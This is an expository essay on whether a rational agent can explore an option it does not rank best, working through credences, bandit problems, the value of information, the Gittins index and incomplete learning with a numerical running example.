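# Exploration and belief: whether a rational agent can try an action it does not believe best

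## The question, and an example to test the answers on

In decision theory, statistics and machine learning, exploration means trying an option that looks worse than another because the result may improve later choices. A doctor explores by giving some patients a new drug she has doubts about, and a commuter by taking a different road one morning to see how long it takes. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) traces Thompson sampling, a well-known method of exploring, to a 1933 proposal for dividing patients between two treatments in a clinical trial. By 2017, companies including Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn were using the method.

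On a common view, a rational agent (a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program) does what it believes is best. An agent that explores seems to take one option while believing another is better. Either the explorer is irrational, which is hard to accept in the doctor's case, or part of this description is wrong.

Exploring sounds like acting against one's beliefs about what is best, because exploiting is usually defined as acting on them. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015), a survey of learning methods that represent uncertainty by probabilities, contrasts exploration with exploitation, which it describes as selecting the option the agent believes is optimal. *Bandit Problems*, by the economists Bergemann and Välimäki, similarly defines exploitation as playing the option that the agent believes will give the best payoff.

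### Degrees of belief

"Believes it worse" describes the doctor's state of mind too coarsely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* starts from the idea that beliefs vary in strength. A credence is that strength expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, so someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in it. Most philosophers in this tradition accept two norms for credences. Credences in a set of possibilities, exactly one of which must be true, should add up to 1. When new evidence comes in, the agent should drop its credence in every possibility the evidence rules out to 0 and scale up the rest by a common factor so that they add up to 1 again.

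A doctor might have a credence of 0.3 that the new drug is better than the old one. The doctor does not believe, in the everyday sense, that the new drug is better, but is far from sure that it is worse. Only an agent who is unsure in this way has anything to find out. If the credence were exactly 0, scaling it up would never help, because any multiple of 0 is 0.

An agent's credences affect its choices through expected payoff. To calculate an action's expected payoff, the agent multiplies each payoff the action might bring by its credence that the action will bring it, and adds up the results. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains has an expected payoff of $30 for someone whose credence in rain is 0.3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple principle linking belief to action, which implies that this person may reasonably buy the ticket at any price up to $30. The principle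 assumes that the agent cares only about the payoff. A person who loathes the anxiety of betting may rightly refuse a cheap ticket.

A lottery ticket is also an incomplete illustration, because its result has no bearing on later decisions. Trying a new drug produces a result for one patient and evidence about how the doctor should treat later ones. The price of a single ticket does not include the value of such evidence.

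### Bandit problems and greedy choice

The standard model of choices that also give the agent information is the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it chose. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old slang term for a slot machine. For example, a gambler faces a machine with several levers whose odds are unknown, and pulling one lever doesn't show what the others would have paid.

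Greedy choice means always taking the action with the highest expected payoff in the present round, which seems to be what "do what you believe best" requires. Russo and colleagues simulated a greedy agent choosing among three levers that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The agent doesn't know these rates. It starts out treating every success rate as equally likely, so it expects a rate of 0.5 from each lever. If it begins with the 70% lever and wins twice, its expectation for that lever rises to 0.75 while the other two stay at 0.5, so it pulls the same lever again. With more pulls, its estimate settles near the correct value of 0.7. Because that is still above 0.5, the agent may never try the 90% lever. Over ten thousand simulated runs of a thousand rounds each, the greedy agent did not always end up on the best lever.

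None of the agent's beliefs in that example seems careless. The agent is right about the lever it plays, and 0.5 was a fair guess about levers it had never pulled. But its choices no longer produce evidence that could correct the guess. The textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation* makes the general point that an agent gets good estimates only for actions it has tried many times.

Choosing something other than the greedy option is not enough to count as exploration, however, as another example from Russo and colleagues shows. An agent has pulled one lever a thousand times and won 600 times, pulled a second a thousand times and won 400 times, and pulled a third only five times and won twice. It expects a success rate of about 0.6 from the first lever and about 0.4 from each of the others. Pulling the second lever would waste a round, because after a thousand pulls there is practically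 no chance that it is the best of the three, whereas the third still has a probability of about 0.18 of being the best.

In the sense that matters for the puzzle, an agent explores when it takes an action that does not have the highest expected payoff in the present round, and the result may change what it chooses later. An agent that takes the greedy option and happens to learn from it has not explored, and its choice is not puzzling.

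### The running example

The accounts of exploration are easier to compare on an example small enough to work by hand. An agent chooses between two options in every round, and the rounds never end. It knows that the familiar option gives a reward of 0.5 each time. It has never tried the new option, which is either good and gives a reward of 1 each time, or bad and gives 0 each time, so a single try would reveal which it is. The agent's credence that the new option is good is *p*.

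The agent values later payoffs less, multiplying each by a discount factor of 0.9 for every round it has to wait. A payoff of 1 therefore counts as 0.9 if it comes in the next round and 0.81 if it comes in the round after that. The discount can represent impatience, or a one-in-ten chance after each round that the game stops. It also gives an endless series of payoffs a finite total. A payoff of 1 in every round adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., which equals 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. A good new option is therefore worth 10, and the familiar option, which pays half as much per round, is worth 5.

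If the new option turns out bad, the agent gets 0 this round and can go back to the familiar option in the next. The familiar option's payoffs from then on are worth 0.9 × 5, or 4.5.

| What happens | Payoff this round | Payoff in each later round | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stays with the familiar option | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| It tries the new option, which is good, and keeps it | 1 | 1 | 10 |
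| It tries the new option, which is bad, and goes back | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The example is simpler than real medicine, where one patient does not show how well a drug works and a doctor does not know the old drug's success rate exactly. But taking the familiar option still never changes *p*, which is what trapped the greedy agent at the slot machine. If *p* starts below 0.5, a greedy agent will take the familiar option in the first round, learn nothing about the new one, and face the same choice with the same credence in every later round.

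### Two rankings from the same beliefs

What do this agent's beliefs imply about which option is best? This question has two readings, which can give different answers.

The immediate ranking orders actions by their expected payoff in the present round alone, given the agent's beliefs. In the example, the new option's expected payoff this round is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, and the familiar option pays 0.5, so the familiar option ranks first whenever *p* is below 0.5.

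The whole-plan ranking orders actions by their expected total payoff under the same beliefs, including the value of what each action teaches for later choices. If *p* is only slightly below 0.5, the familiar option is still narrowly ahead in the immediate ranking. Over the whole run, though, the familiar option yields a certain 5, while trying the new one gives a nearly even chance of 10 or 4.5, so the new option is clearly ahead. The agent's credence is the same in both comparisons. The agent also gains nothing by delaying, because it would learn nothing while it waited. So if trying the new option beats staying with the familiar one at all, trying it now beats trying it later.

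The general definition fits in one line. Write *b* for the agent's present credences, *r*(*a*, *b*) for the expected payoff of action *a* this round given those credences, and *b*′ for the credences it will have after seeing the result. With a discount factor γ, the value of the agent's position is

V(*b*) = max over *a* of [ *r*(*a*, *b*) + γ × the expected value of V(*b*′) ].

The immediate ranking orders actions only by *r*(*a*, *b*). The whole-plan ranking orders them by everything inside the brackets. Information affects this ranking through *b*′, because an action that may change the agent's credences may also lead to better choices later. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues use an equation of this form to define a Bayes-optimal policy, a plan with the highest expected total payoff by the agent's own credences. They point out that such a plan selects actions both for the reward they yield and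 for information the agent can then use to get more reward.

If only one round is left, the second term drops out and the two rankings coincide. In the three-lever case from *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, an agent on its last round should therefore pull the 0.6 lever. The tutorial argues that the same agent, with the same beliefs, should instead try the lever it has pulled only five times if many rounds remain.

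"An action its beliefs rank below the best" can therefore mean an action below the top of the immediate ranking or one below the top of the whole-plan ranking. Bergemann and Välimäki's definition of exploitation has the same ambiguity, since the option an agent believes will give "the best payoff" could be the one with the best immediate payoff or the one that leads to the best total. Much of the apparent paradox comes from switching between the two meanings. Both rankings express the agent's beliefs, so an agent that follows the whole-plan ranking instead of the immediate one is still acting on what it believes.

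### Three questions and four answers

With the rankings apart, the original puzzle breaks up into three questions.

Can a rational agent choose an action that it does not rank best for immediate results? Exploring means choosing such an action, so anyone who answers no must hold that rational agents never explore.

May a rational agent choose against its whole-plan ranking? This is much more to allow, because the ranking already includes what the agent expects to learn and what it expects to gain from learning it. An agent that goes against the ranking accepts a lower expected total by its own estimate, so anyone defending the choice has to find a reason that the ranking leaves out.

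Must the agent's beliefs change for it to do either? The credence in the running example moves to 1 or 0 after a try, and nobody disputes that it should. The dispute is over whether anything must change *before* the try, so that the agent comes to think better of the new option than its evidence warrants and tries it for that reason. An agent that tries the new option because of a coin toss has changed its action without changing *p*, so a person can allow choices against either ranking and still insist that credences change only in response to evidence.

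In the LessWrong discussion *individual vs group epistemic rationality*, the commenter wedrifid argued that a rational agent can do anything an irrational agent does because of flawed beliefs, but do it because it is the best thing to do. An overconfident agent with *p* at 0.8 would try the new option because it believes that option is best. An agent with *p* at 0.3 can also try it if there is good reason to, without being overconfident.

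In *Exploring by Believing*, the philosopher Aronowitz (2021) argues that belief itself can involve a trade-off of this kind. An agent may have to choose between a way of believing that it expects to be more accurate on the current evidence and another that it expects to bring more chances to learn and more accuracy in the long run. Aronowitz argues that choosing the second is sometimes rationally permissible, not that exploration requires it. Even this weaker claim implies that the evidence an agent already has doesn't always settle what it may believe.

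Four answers to the puzzle have defenders. The first is that a worthwhile try already tops the agent's ranking of whole plans once the agent includes the value of information, which is how much it expects to gain from choosing after learning something instead of before. The second is forced exploration, a rule that makes the agent try options at set times or at random, whatever it believes. Its defenders can cite the observation, recounted in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025), that any procedure for maximizing long-run average reward must try every option infinitely often. The third is that the explorer acts on a belief it does not hold. It does this either by Thompson sampling, which means drawing one hypothesis at random in proportion to the agent's credence in it and acting as if it were true, or by optimism, which means choosing as if each uncertain option were about as good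 as the evidence allows. The fourth is that action has an attitude of its own, acceptance, which means using a claim as a premise for action or research without believing it. *Is Scientific Theory Commitment Doxastic or Practical* (2003) draws a similar distinction between commitment to a theory's truth and a practical commitment to behave in accordance with it.

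## The view that exploring is already the best choice

In the running example, an agent with a credence of 0.3 in the new option expects a payoff of 0.3 from it this round, while the familiar option gives a sure 0.5. Trying the new option therefore lowers the agent's expected payoff this round by 0.2. Those who think exploring needs no change of belief ask what the agent gets in return.

Trying the new option lets the agent choose better in every later round. If the new option is good, the agent keeps it and earns 0.5 more per round than it would with the familiar one. If it is bad, the agent goes back to the familiar one and loses nothing more. The expected gain is 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15, in each later round. Ignoring the discount for now, one later round doesn't make up for the initial expected loss of 0.2, but two do, so trying the new option has the higher expected total if the run lasts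 three rounds or more.

| Rounds in the run | Familiar option throughout | New option first, then the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 6.15 |

The agent's credence that the new option is good determines both the expected loss from trying it and the expected gain in later rounds. With a credence of 0.1, the agent would expect to lose 0.4 on the try and gain only 0.05 per later round, so it would come out ahead only over ten rounds or more. Over a run that long, trying the new option is the best choice by the agent's own estimate, even though it is 90% sure the option is bad.

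With a discount factor of 0.9 and no last round, the rounds after the first together count for as much as nine undiscounted ones, because 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 9. The expected totals are therefore the same as for ten rounds without discounting, 6.15 for trying the new option and 5 for never trying it. Trying it has the higher expected total whenever the agent's credence that it is good is above 1/11, or about 0.09. Below that, the agent never tries the new option even if it is good, which critics of the view raise as an objection.

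### Free evidence never lowers expected payoff

The gain of 0.15 per round assumes that the agent chooses better once it knows more. That assumption needs a proof, because true evidence can lead to a worse choice. In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) imagines someone with a credence of 1/3 each in sun, wind and rain. Staying in is worth 8 whatever the weather. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so the person prefers to stay in. Then they learn that it isn't raining. Going out now has an expected payoff of 10, so they go out, and if the day is windy they get 6 instead of 8.

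Before looking, this person should still want to know whether it is raining. Two times in three they will learn that it isn't, and they will go out and expect 10. Otherwise they will stay in and get 8. The average is about 9.3, which is more than the 8 they can get without looking.

In general, an agent that can look at free evidence before choosing never has a lower expected payoff, by its present credences, than if it chose straight away. Frank Ramsey proved this in the 1920s, in a note that remained in manuscript until it appeared as Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a version of the argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Leonard Savage proved the result independently in 1954, and I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967.

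For the proof, suppose the agent must pick one action and can first see the result of some free test. Write P(*H*) for its credence in a hypothesis *H*, P(*E* | *H*) for its credence that the test will give result *E* if *H* is true, and *u*(*a*, *H*) for the payoff of action *a* if *H* is true. For each action and each result, let

f(*a*, *E*) = the sum over all *H* of P(*H*) × P(*E* | *H*) × *u*(*a*, *H*).

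This is the part of the action's expected payoff that comes from cases where the result is *E*. The test gives exactly one result, so adding these parts over all results gives the action's ordinary expected payoff.

An agent that chooses now has to take one action for all results, and the best it can get is

max over *a* of [ the sum over *E* of f(*a*, *E*) ].

An agent that looks first can take a different action for each result. After seeing *E*, its expected payoff from action *a* is f(*a*, *E*) divided by the probability of *E*. Averaging over the results multiplies by that probability again, so the two cancel and the agent can expect

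the sum over *E* of [ max over *a* of f(*a*, *E*) ].

The second quantity can't be smaller than the first, because an agent that has seen the evidence can always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. For each result, the best action does at least as well as the action the agent would have chosen without looking, so the same is true of the sum over all the results.

Suppose that only one round of the running example is left, and a friend who has already tried the new option offers to tell the agent which kind it is. The values of f are then:

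| Action | If the friend reports "good" | If the friend reports "bad" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar option | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| New option | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Best action for each report | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Without the friend's report, the agent must choose one row, and the better row is worth 0.5. The report lets the agent take the best entry from each column, which is worth 0.65. The difference of 0.15 equals the agent's gain in each later round after trying the option itself.

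### When evidence is worth something, and what it costs

Free evidence has zero value to an agent if the same action would remain best whatever the result. According to Pettigrew, the value is positive if the agent gives some credence to a result after which its original choice would no longer be best.

Evidence has value only if it might change the agent's choices. Suppose a weak test of the new option will move the agent's credence from 0.3 to either 0.4 or 0.2, with equal probability. If one round is left, the agent will take the familiar option after either result, so the test has no value. The test also has no value at the start of an endless run, because both 0.4 and 0.2 are above 1/11 and the agent will try the new option after either result.

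The gain can be seen by graphing the quantity Ramsey used in his proof, the expected payoff of the agent's best action as a function of the agent's credence. With one round left in the running example, this payoff is the larger of 0.5 and *p*, so the graph is flat up to *p* = 0.5 and rises after that. Learning the truth moves the credence to 0 or 1, where the best action is worth 0.5 or 1. The average payoff after learning lies on the straight line between those two ends. At *p* = 0.3, the line is at 0.65 and the graph is at 0.5, so the average gain is 0.15. Ramsey assumed that the agent can adjust its action by small degrees, as a bettor can adjust a stake. The graph then curves everywhere, and any relevant evidence brings some gain. With only two actions, the graph has straight stretches, which is why the weak test can be worth nothing.

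The proof assumes little about how the agent learns. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms derives the theorem from the shape of this graph and one condition, that the agent's present credence must equal the credence it expects to have afterwards, on average. In the running example, that average is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. The condition also means that an agent about to try the new option doesn't expect the trial to improve its opinion of the option. It expects to find out how good the option is, and thinks bad news is more likely.

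Good's theorem doesn't by itself show that anyone should explore. It covers free evidence that has no effect on the outcomes the agent is choosing among and that the agent will use rationally, and it can fail when those conditions aren't met. Good limited his advice to observations that are free or nearly so. Exploring is never free in this sense, since the agent gives up some payoff to get the evidence. Under its conditions, the theorem guarantees only that the evidence from a try can't have a negative expected value. The agent still has to compare that value with the payoff it gives up, and in a one-round run the payoff it gives up will be greater.

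### Planning with the credence as part of the state

The comparison is more complicated when one try doesn't settle the matter, because the agent must decide after each result whether to try again. The equation for V(*b*) given earlier covers this case. It is an instance of Bellman's equation, the standard equation for planning over many steps, with the agent's credences included in its state.

Including the agent's credences in the description of its situation turns a problem with unknown facts into one where the agent knows all the rules. The agent doesn't know whether the new option is good, but it knows that trying it will move its credence to 1 with probability 0.3 and to 0 with probability 0.7. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) explains that the agent's current belief is a sufficient summary of everything it has done and seen, so the best plan depends on the past only through that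 belief.

In the running example there are just three credences to consider. At a credence of 1 the agent takes the new option forever, so V(1) = 10. At 0 it takes the familiar option forever, so V(0) = 5. At 0.3 it compares two actions:

- New option now: 0.3 + 0.9 × (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5) = 6.15
- Familiar option now: 0.5 + 0.9 × V(0.3) = 0.5 + 0.9 × 6.15 = 6.035

The familiar option is worth more than 5 here because the calculation assumes that the agent will choose well afterwards, which means trying the new option one round later. Trying it now is still better. The agent ranks whole plans by these two numbers, which it calculates from a credence that stays at 0.3 until the result comes in.

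Bayes-optimal plans of this kind often look worse at first. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a driver on an unfamiliar racetrack who begins by accelerating and braking a few times to find out how slippery it is. This slows the first lap, and a driver who already knew the track wouldn't do it. In the running example, an agent that knew from the start which kind of option it had would get 6.5 on average. The exploring agent averages 6.15 because there is a 70% chance that it wastes one round and gets 0.5 less.

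In some problems, the first steps of the best plan bring no reward. *On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying Epistemic Actions in POMDPs* describes a small maze where an agent starts between two squares, one of which is the goal. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 10 for stepping on the wrong square. It can find out which is which only from a third square, on the far side of the maze, so the best plan is to walk away from both possible goals, look, and come back. An observer who didn't know about the third square might think the agent was wrong about where the possible goals were.

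The same post measures the information value of an action as its total value minus what it would be worth if the agent could never see any results. In the running example, trying the new option would be worth 4.8 without seeing results, because the agent would get 0.3 this round and then take the familiar option from the next round on. With results visible, it is worth 6.15, so its information value is 1.35, or 0.15 for each of the nine later rounds. But the familiar option also gets an information value of 6.035 − 5 = 1.035, although taking it teaches the agent nothing. This happens because the subtraction also counts what the agent will learn by trying the new option later, and the post notes a similar problem in the maze. An action's total value is well defined, but it is harder to divide that value between payoff and learning.

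### The Gittins index

When an agent has many unknown options, its position includes its credences about all of them, so the number of possible positions grows exponentially with the number of options. If each of ten options could leave the agent in any of a hundred states of belief, there would be 100¹⁰ combinations. For a long time, some experts thought these bandit problems had no usable solution. In the 1970s, the statistician John Gittins showed that an agent can solve a large class of them by calculating a single number for each option separately and always taking the option with the highest number.

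In *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, Weber explains an unknown option's Gittins index by comparing the option with an imaginary one that pays a known amount λ every round. The agent will take the sure payoff if λ is high enough and try the unknown option first if λ is low enough. The index is the λ at which the agent is indifferent between the two.

The calculation is short in the running example. Taking λ in every round is worth λ/(1 − 0.9), or 10λ. An agent that tries the new option gets 10 if it is good. If it is bad, the agent gets 0 this round and λ in every round after that, which is worth 9λ. The agent is indifferent when

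10λ = *p* × 10 + (1 − *p*) × 9λ,

and solving for λ gives

index = *p* / (1 − 0.9(1 − *p*)).

At a credence of 0.3, the index is 0.3/0.37, or about 0.81. The agent should therefore try the new option over any sure payoff below 0.81 per round, including 0.5. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) also gives this rule for choosing between one uncertain option and a sure payoff. The agent "experiments" if the index is above the sure payoff and "avoids" if it is below.

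The index depends on how much the agent cares about the future. If the discount factor is γ instead of 0.9, the formula becomes *p* / (1 − γ(1 − *p*)), which gives the following values at a credence of 0.3:

| Discount factor | Index of the new option | Does the agent try it instead of taking 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | Yes |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | Yes |

An agent that cares only about the present round values the new option at its expected payoff, 0.3, while a very patient agent values it at nearly 1, its payoff if it turns out to be good. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds* (2019) proves a related result for agents whose credences about an option's average payoff follow a bell curve. As the agent becomes more patient, the index approaches a point in the upper tail of that curve, roughly the highest average payoff the agent still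 finds plausible.

A patient agent can therefore seem more optimistic than it is. It turns down a sure 0.8 for the new option while expecting only 0.3 from it, so an observer might wrongly conclude that it expects more than 0.8. The index is higher than the expected payoff because it includes the value of being able to stop after one bad result.

Weber also gives a medical case with a discount factor of 0.9, in which the agent starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. One drug has had two successes and three failures, and another has had six successes and seven failures, so their expected success rates are 3/7 and 7/15, or about 0.43 and 0.47. Both indices are between 0.51 and 0.52, but the first drug's is slightly higher because the agent has seen it used only five times and has more to learn about it. A doctor who follows the index will give the next patient the first drug,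 even though its expected success rate is lower.

### Why following the highest index is the best plan

The proof in *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* (Weber, 1992) treats the index as a price. Suppose a casino charges a gambler a fee for each round he plays an option. It sets the fee at the most he would pay to start playing, given that he can stop at any time. For the new option this fee is 0.81. If bad results would make him stop, the casino lowers the fee just enough to keep him playing, but it never raises the fee after good results.

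On these terms the gambler's expected rewards never exceed his expected fees, however he moves between options. The two are equal if he never leaves an option while it is worth more than its current fee. On the new option, for example, he expects rewards of 0.3 × 10 = 3. He pays 0.81 per round, forever if the option is good and once if it is bad, so his expected fees are 0.81 × (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1), which is also about 3.

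Now suppose the gambler always plays the option with the highest index. He never leaves an option too early, so he breaks even, and his expected rewards equal the fees he pays. He also pays the highest fees first, and since later payments count for less, no other order of play gives a larger discounted total of fees. Under any other plan, his expected rewards would be at most the fees he paid, and those fees would be no larger, so no other plan has a higher expected reward.

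The argument requires each option's fees to depend only on that option's own history. Scully and Terenin (2025) point out in *The Gittins Index* that the guarantee can fail if the options' payoffs are correlated, so that trying one teaches the agent about another. It also fails, in general, if the run has a fixed last round. In those cases a Bayes-optimal plan still exists, but the agent can no longer find it by calculating a separate number for each option.

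### Howard's clairvoyant and a shortcut

In 1966 Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, proposed a simpler way to value information. He asked how much a decision-maker would pay a clairvoyant to remove the uncertainty before the choice. That amount is the value of perfect information. In the running example with one round left, it is 0.65 − 0.5, or 0.15.

At the start of an endless run, the agent would pay the clairvoyant only 6.5 − 6.15, or 0.35. The amount is low, even though the information will be useful for many rounds, because the agent can get the same information by trying the option. The clairvoyant can save it only the round it might waste. If the agent could not try the option and then switch back, it would stay with the familiar one at 5, and the clairvoyant would be worth 6.5 − 5, or 1.5.

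Dearden, Friedman and Andre (1999), in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, turned Howard's idea into a rule for computer programs that learn by acting. Their program estimates how much it would gain by learning an action's true long-run value. It gains only if this knowledge would change its choice, either because an action that seemed inferior turns out to be better than the current favorite or because the favorite turns out to be worse than the runner-up. The gain is the difference in value between the action it would switch to and the one it would otherwise have taken. For each action, the program averages this gain over its credences and adds the result to the action's expected value. It then takes the action with the highest sum.

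Suppose the program assigns one action a certain value of 5 and another an equal chance of being worth 8 or 1. The uncertain action has an expected value of 4.5. The program gains 3 by switching if that action turns out to be worth 8 and nothing if it turns out to be worth 1, so the average gain is 1.5. Adding this gain gives the uncertain action a score of 4.5 + 1.5 = 6. The known action scores 5 because there is nothing left to learn about it, so the program tries the uncertain one. As the program becomes more certain of the values, the added gain shrinks to 0 and the program goes back to greedy choice.

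Dearden and colleagues tested the rule in two mazes, of 18 and 56 states, where the program earned 1 for each flag it carried to a goal and lost 10 for entering a trap square. They compared several versions with prioritized sweeping, a standard learning method of the time, averaging over ten runs. In the smaller maze, all versions did better than the standard method except those that used very few samples to represent their uncertainty. They visited the trap a few times, estimated that it was probably bad, and then avoided it. In the larger maze, they explored more widely and earned more early on. The tests were small, but the programs tried unfamiliar actions without a separate instruction to explore, because their own estimates implied that learning about those actions was valuable.

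### Which ranking the explorer goes against

At a credence of 0.3, the agent in the running example ranks the familiar option higher for the present round (0.5 to 0.3) but the new option higher over the whole run (6.15 to 6.035). If it tries the new option, it goes against its immediate ranking and follows its whole-plan ranking. On this view, a rational explorer always goes against the first ranking and follows the second.

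The view also explains what would be wrong with raising one's credence in order to explore. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.05. The new option is then worth 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 4.5, or about 4.8, and the agent should stay with the familiar one, which is worth 5. An agent that had raised its credence to 0.8 would try the new option and, judged by the evidence, lose about 0.2 in expected value. If the evidence supported a credence of 0.3, inflating it would make no difference, because the agent would try the new option anyway. An agent that explores because of inflated beliefs can't tell which options are worth trying.

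This is a strong answer to anyone who says that exploring requires false beliefs, or acting against one's beliefs about what is best overall. It doesn't show that an agent should never go against its ranking of whole plans, since that depends on whether maximizing expected total payoff by one's own credences is always the right aim. It also doesn't show where the starting credence of 0.3 should come from. *VariBASed* (2026) lists specifying a reasonable starting belief among the practical difficulties of planning this way. If the starting belief is badly off, the plan the agent rates best may still do poorly.

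### What the calculation costs

Most agents can't work out their whole-plan ranking exactly. According to *Belief-State Engine* (2026), finding the best plan over belief states is PSPACE-hard when the number of rounds is limited. It is then at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and many of those have no known fast solution. When the number of rounds is unlimited, the problem is undecidable, so no program can solve every case. The running example is easy only because one try settles everything.

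One common shortcut is to plan without accounting for what the agent will learn. *EUBRL* (2025) describes a method in which the agent holds its belief fixed while it plans, follows the plan for a while, and then updates the belief and plans again. This makes planning much easier. But with the credence fixed at 0.3, the new option appears to yield 0.3 in every round forever, for a total of 3, while the familiar option yields a total of 5. The agent takes the familiar option, learns nothing, and makes the same plan next time. Planning many rounds ahead doesn't fix this, so an agent that uses the shortcut needs some additional reason to explore.

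An agent that looks only one step ahead can choose the wrong experiment, as Scully and Terenin show with an example. The agent already has an open box worth 10 and may pay 1 to open either of two closed boxes. Box A contains 14 with probability 1/2, box B contains 18 with probability 1/5, and otherwise each is empty. At the end the agent keeps the contents of one open box. If it could open only one more, A would be the better choice, with an expected net result of 11 against 10.6 for B. But it may open the second box if the first is empty, so starting with B has an expected net result of 11.4, and starting with A only 11.3. The Gittins index ranks the boxes correctly, with 13 for B and 12 for A. The loss from starting with A is only 0.1, but Scully and Terenin cite work showing that in other cases the loss from looking one step ahead can be arbitrarily large.

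An agent that looks only one step ahead can also miss the value of evidence that builds up slowly. The weak test that moves a credence of 0.3 to 0.4 or 0.2 is worth nothing in the last round if the agent can use it only once. If the agent can repeat it, a second favorable result raises the credence to about 0.51 and changes the choice. Two tests are therefore worth a little, but a one-step estimate puts the value of the first at zero, so an agent relying on that estimate would have no reason to begin. Dearden and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is shortsighted in this way, and they name the true value of information as the hardest problem left for future work.

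Other methods take only part of the future into account. Some plan for a sample of the beliefs the agent might come to have, and others play out random continuations from the present belief and average the results. *VariBASed* trains a neural network to approximate the best plan. All these methods can come close to the whole-plan ranking, but they don't reproduce it exactly. An exploratory action chosen this way may or may not be at the top of the agent's true ranking. The agent usually can't check, because checking would require the calculation it was trying to avoid.

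## The view that a learner must sometimes act against its own ranking

An agent that could calculate its whole-plan ranking exactly, and always followed it, might still settle for the worse option. In the running example, a credence of 0.05 is below the threshold of 1/11, so the agent always takes the familiar option, which is worth 5, over trying the new one, which has an expected value of 4.775. If the new option is good, the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10, and it never sees any evidence against its belief.

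This is a case of incomplete learning, in which an agent permanently settles on an inferior option because the better one no longer seems worth trying. Defenders of forced exploration conclude that, to be sure of finding the best option, an agent must sometimes act against even its ranking of whole plans.

Patience reduces the problem. An agent with discount factor γ tries the new option if its credence is above (1 − γ)/(2 − γ). This threshold is 1/11 at a discount factor of 0.9, about 0.048 at 0.95, and about 0.01 at 0.99. An agent with a credence of 0.05 would therefore just be willing to try at 0.95. The threshold is above zero for every discount factor below 1, however, so an agent that is doubtful enough will always refuse.

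### Giving up after bad luck

An agent can reach a credence as low as 0.05 through bad luck, even if it starts with a moderate one. Suppose a good new option pays 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, while a bad one always pays 0. A good option still pays 1 per round on average, but a single 0 no longer shows that the option is bad.

If the agent starts at 0.3, its credence falls to about 0.18 after one failure and about 0.10 after two. With a discount factor of 0.9, one more try is worth 4.5 + 3.25*p*, which is more than 5 only if *p* is above about 0.15, so the agent gives up after two failures. A good option has a one in four chance of failing twice in a row, and the agent then abandons it despite having updated its credence correctly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent would give up only after five failures and would abandon a good option one time in 32.

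Horner and Skrzypacz describe the same pattern in a survey of research on learning and experimentation. The best plan is to use the risky option only while credence in it stays above a cut-off. When the only possible news is good news, experimentation therefore stops unless that news arrives.

Economists first studied incomplete learning in pricing. A monopolist who doesn't know how demand depends on price often faces a bandit problem, since each price it charges brings in some profit and some information. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, showed that a seller who follows the best possible plan, choosing from a finite set of prices, is in general not certain to learn the demand eventually. McLennan (1984) found that a seller who can charge any price in a range may also fail to learn it.

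Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, treated a much wider class of problems, in which an agent acts forever, discounts future payoffs, and may give up some reward now for information. They proved that under general conditions the agent's beliefs converge, though not necessarily to the truth. The best plan leads to complete learning in only some of these problems. Aghion, Bolton, Harris and Jullien (1991) also extended Rothschild's result to fairly general sets of actions. In bandit problems where each option's results give information only about that option, Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, traced incomplete learning to the discounting of future rewards, which prevents complete learning even when the agent follows the Gittins index.

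Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, call it well known that in such problems an agent that discounts future rewards always has some chance of settling on a worse option, even when it follows an optimal plan. The running example avoids this at credences above 1/11 only because a single try resolves the uncertainty. The theorems show that following the whole-plan ranking does not guarantee that the agent will eventually find the truth. They don't imply that the chance of failure is large, and for a patient agent it may be very small.

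### A price that teaches nothing

A seller can also stop learning while charging a price that seems sensible. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, studied a seller who offers a price to each customer in turn and sees only whether they buy. The seller knows that one of two demand curves is correct. At price *x*, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9*x* on the steep curve and 0.8 − 0.3*x* on the flat one. The most profitable price is about 0.78 for the steep curve and 1.33 for the flat one. At a price of 1, a customer is equally likely to buy on either curve, so the seller learns nothing about which curve is correct.

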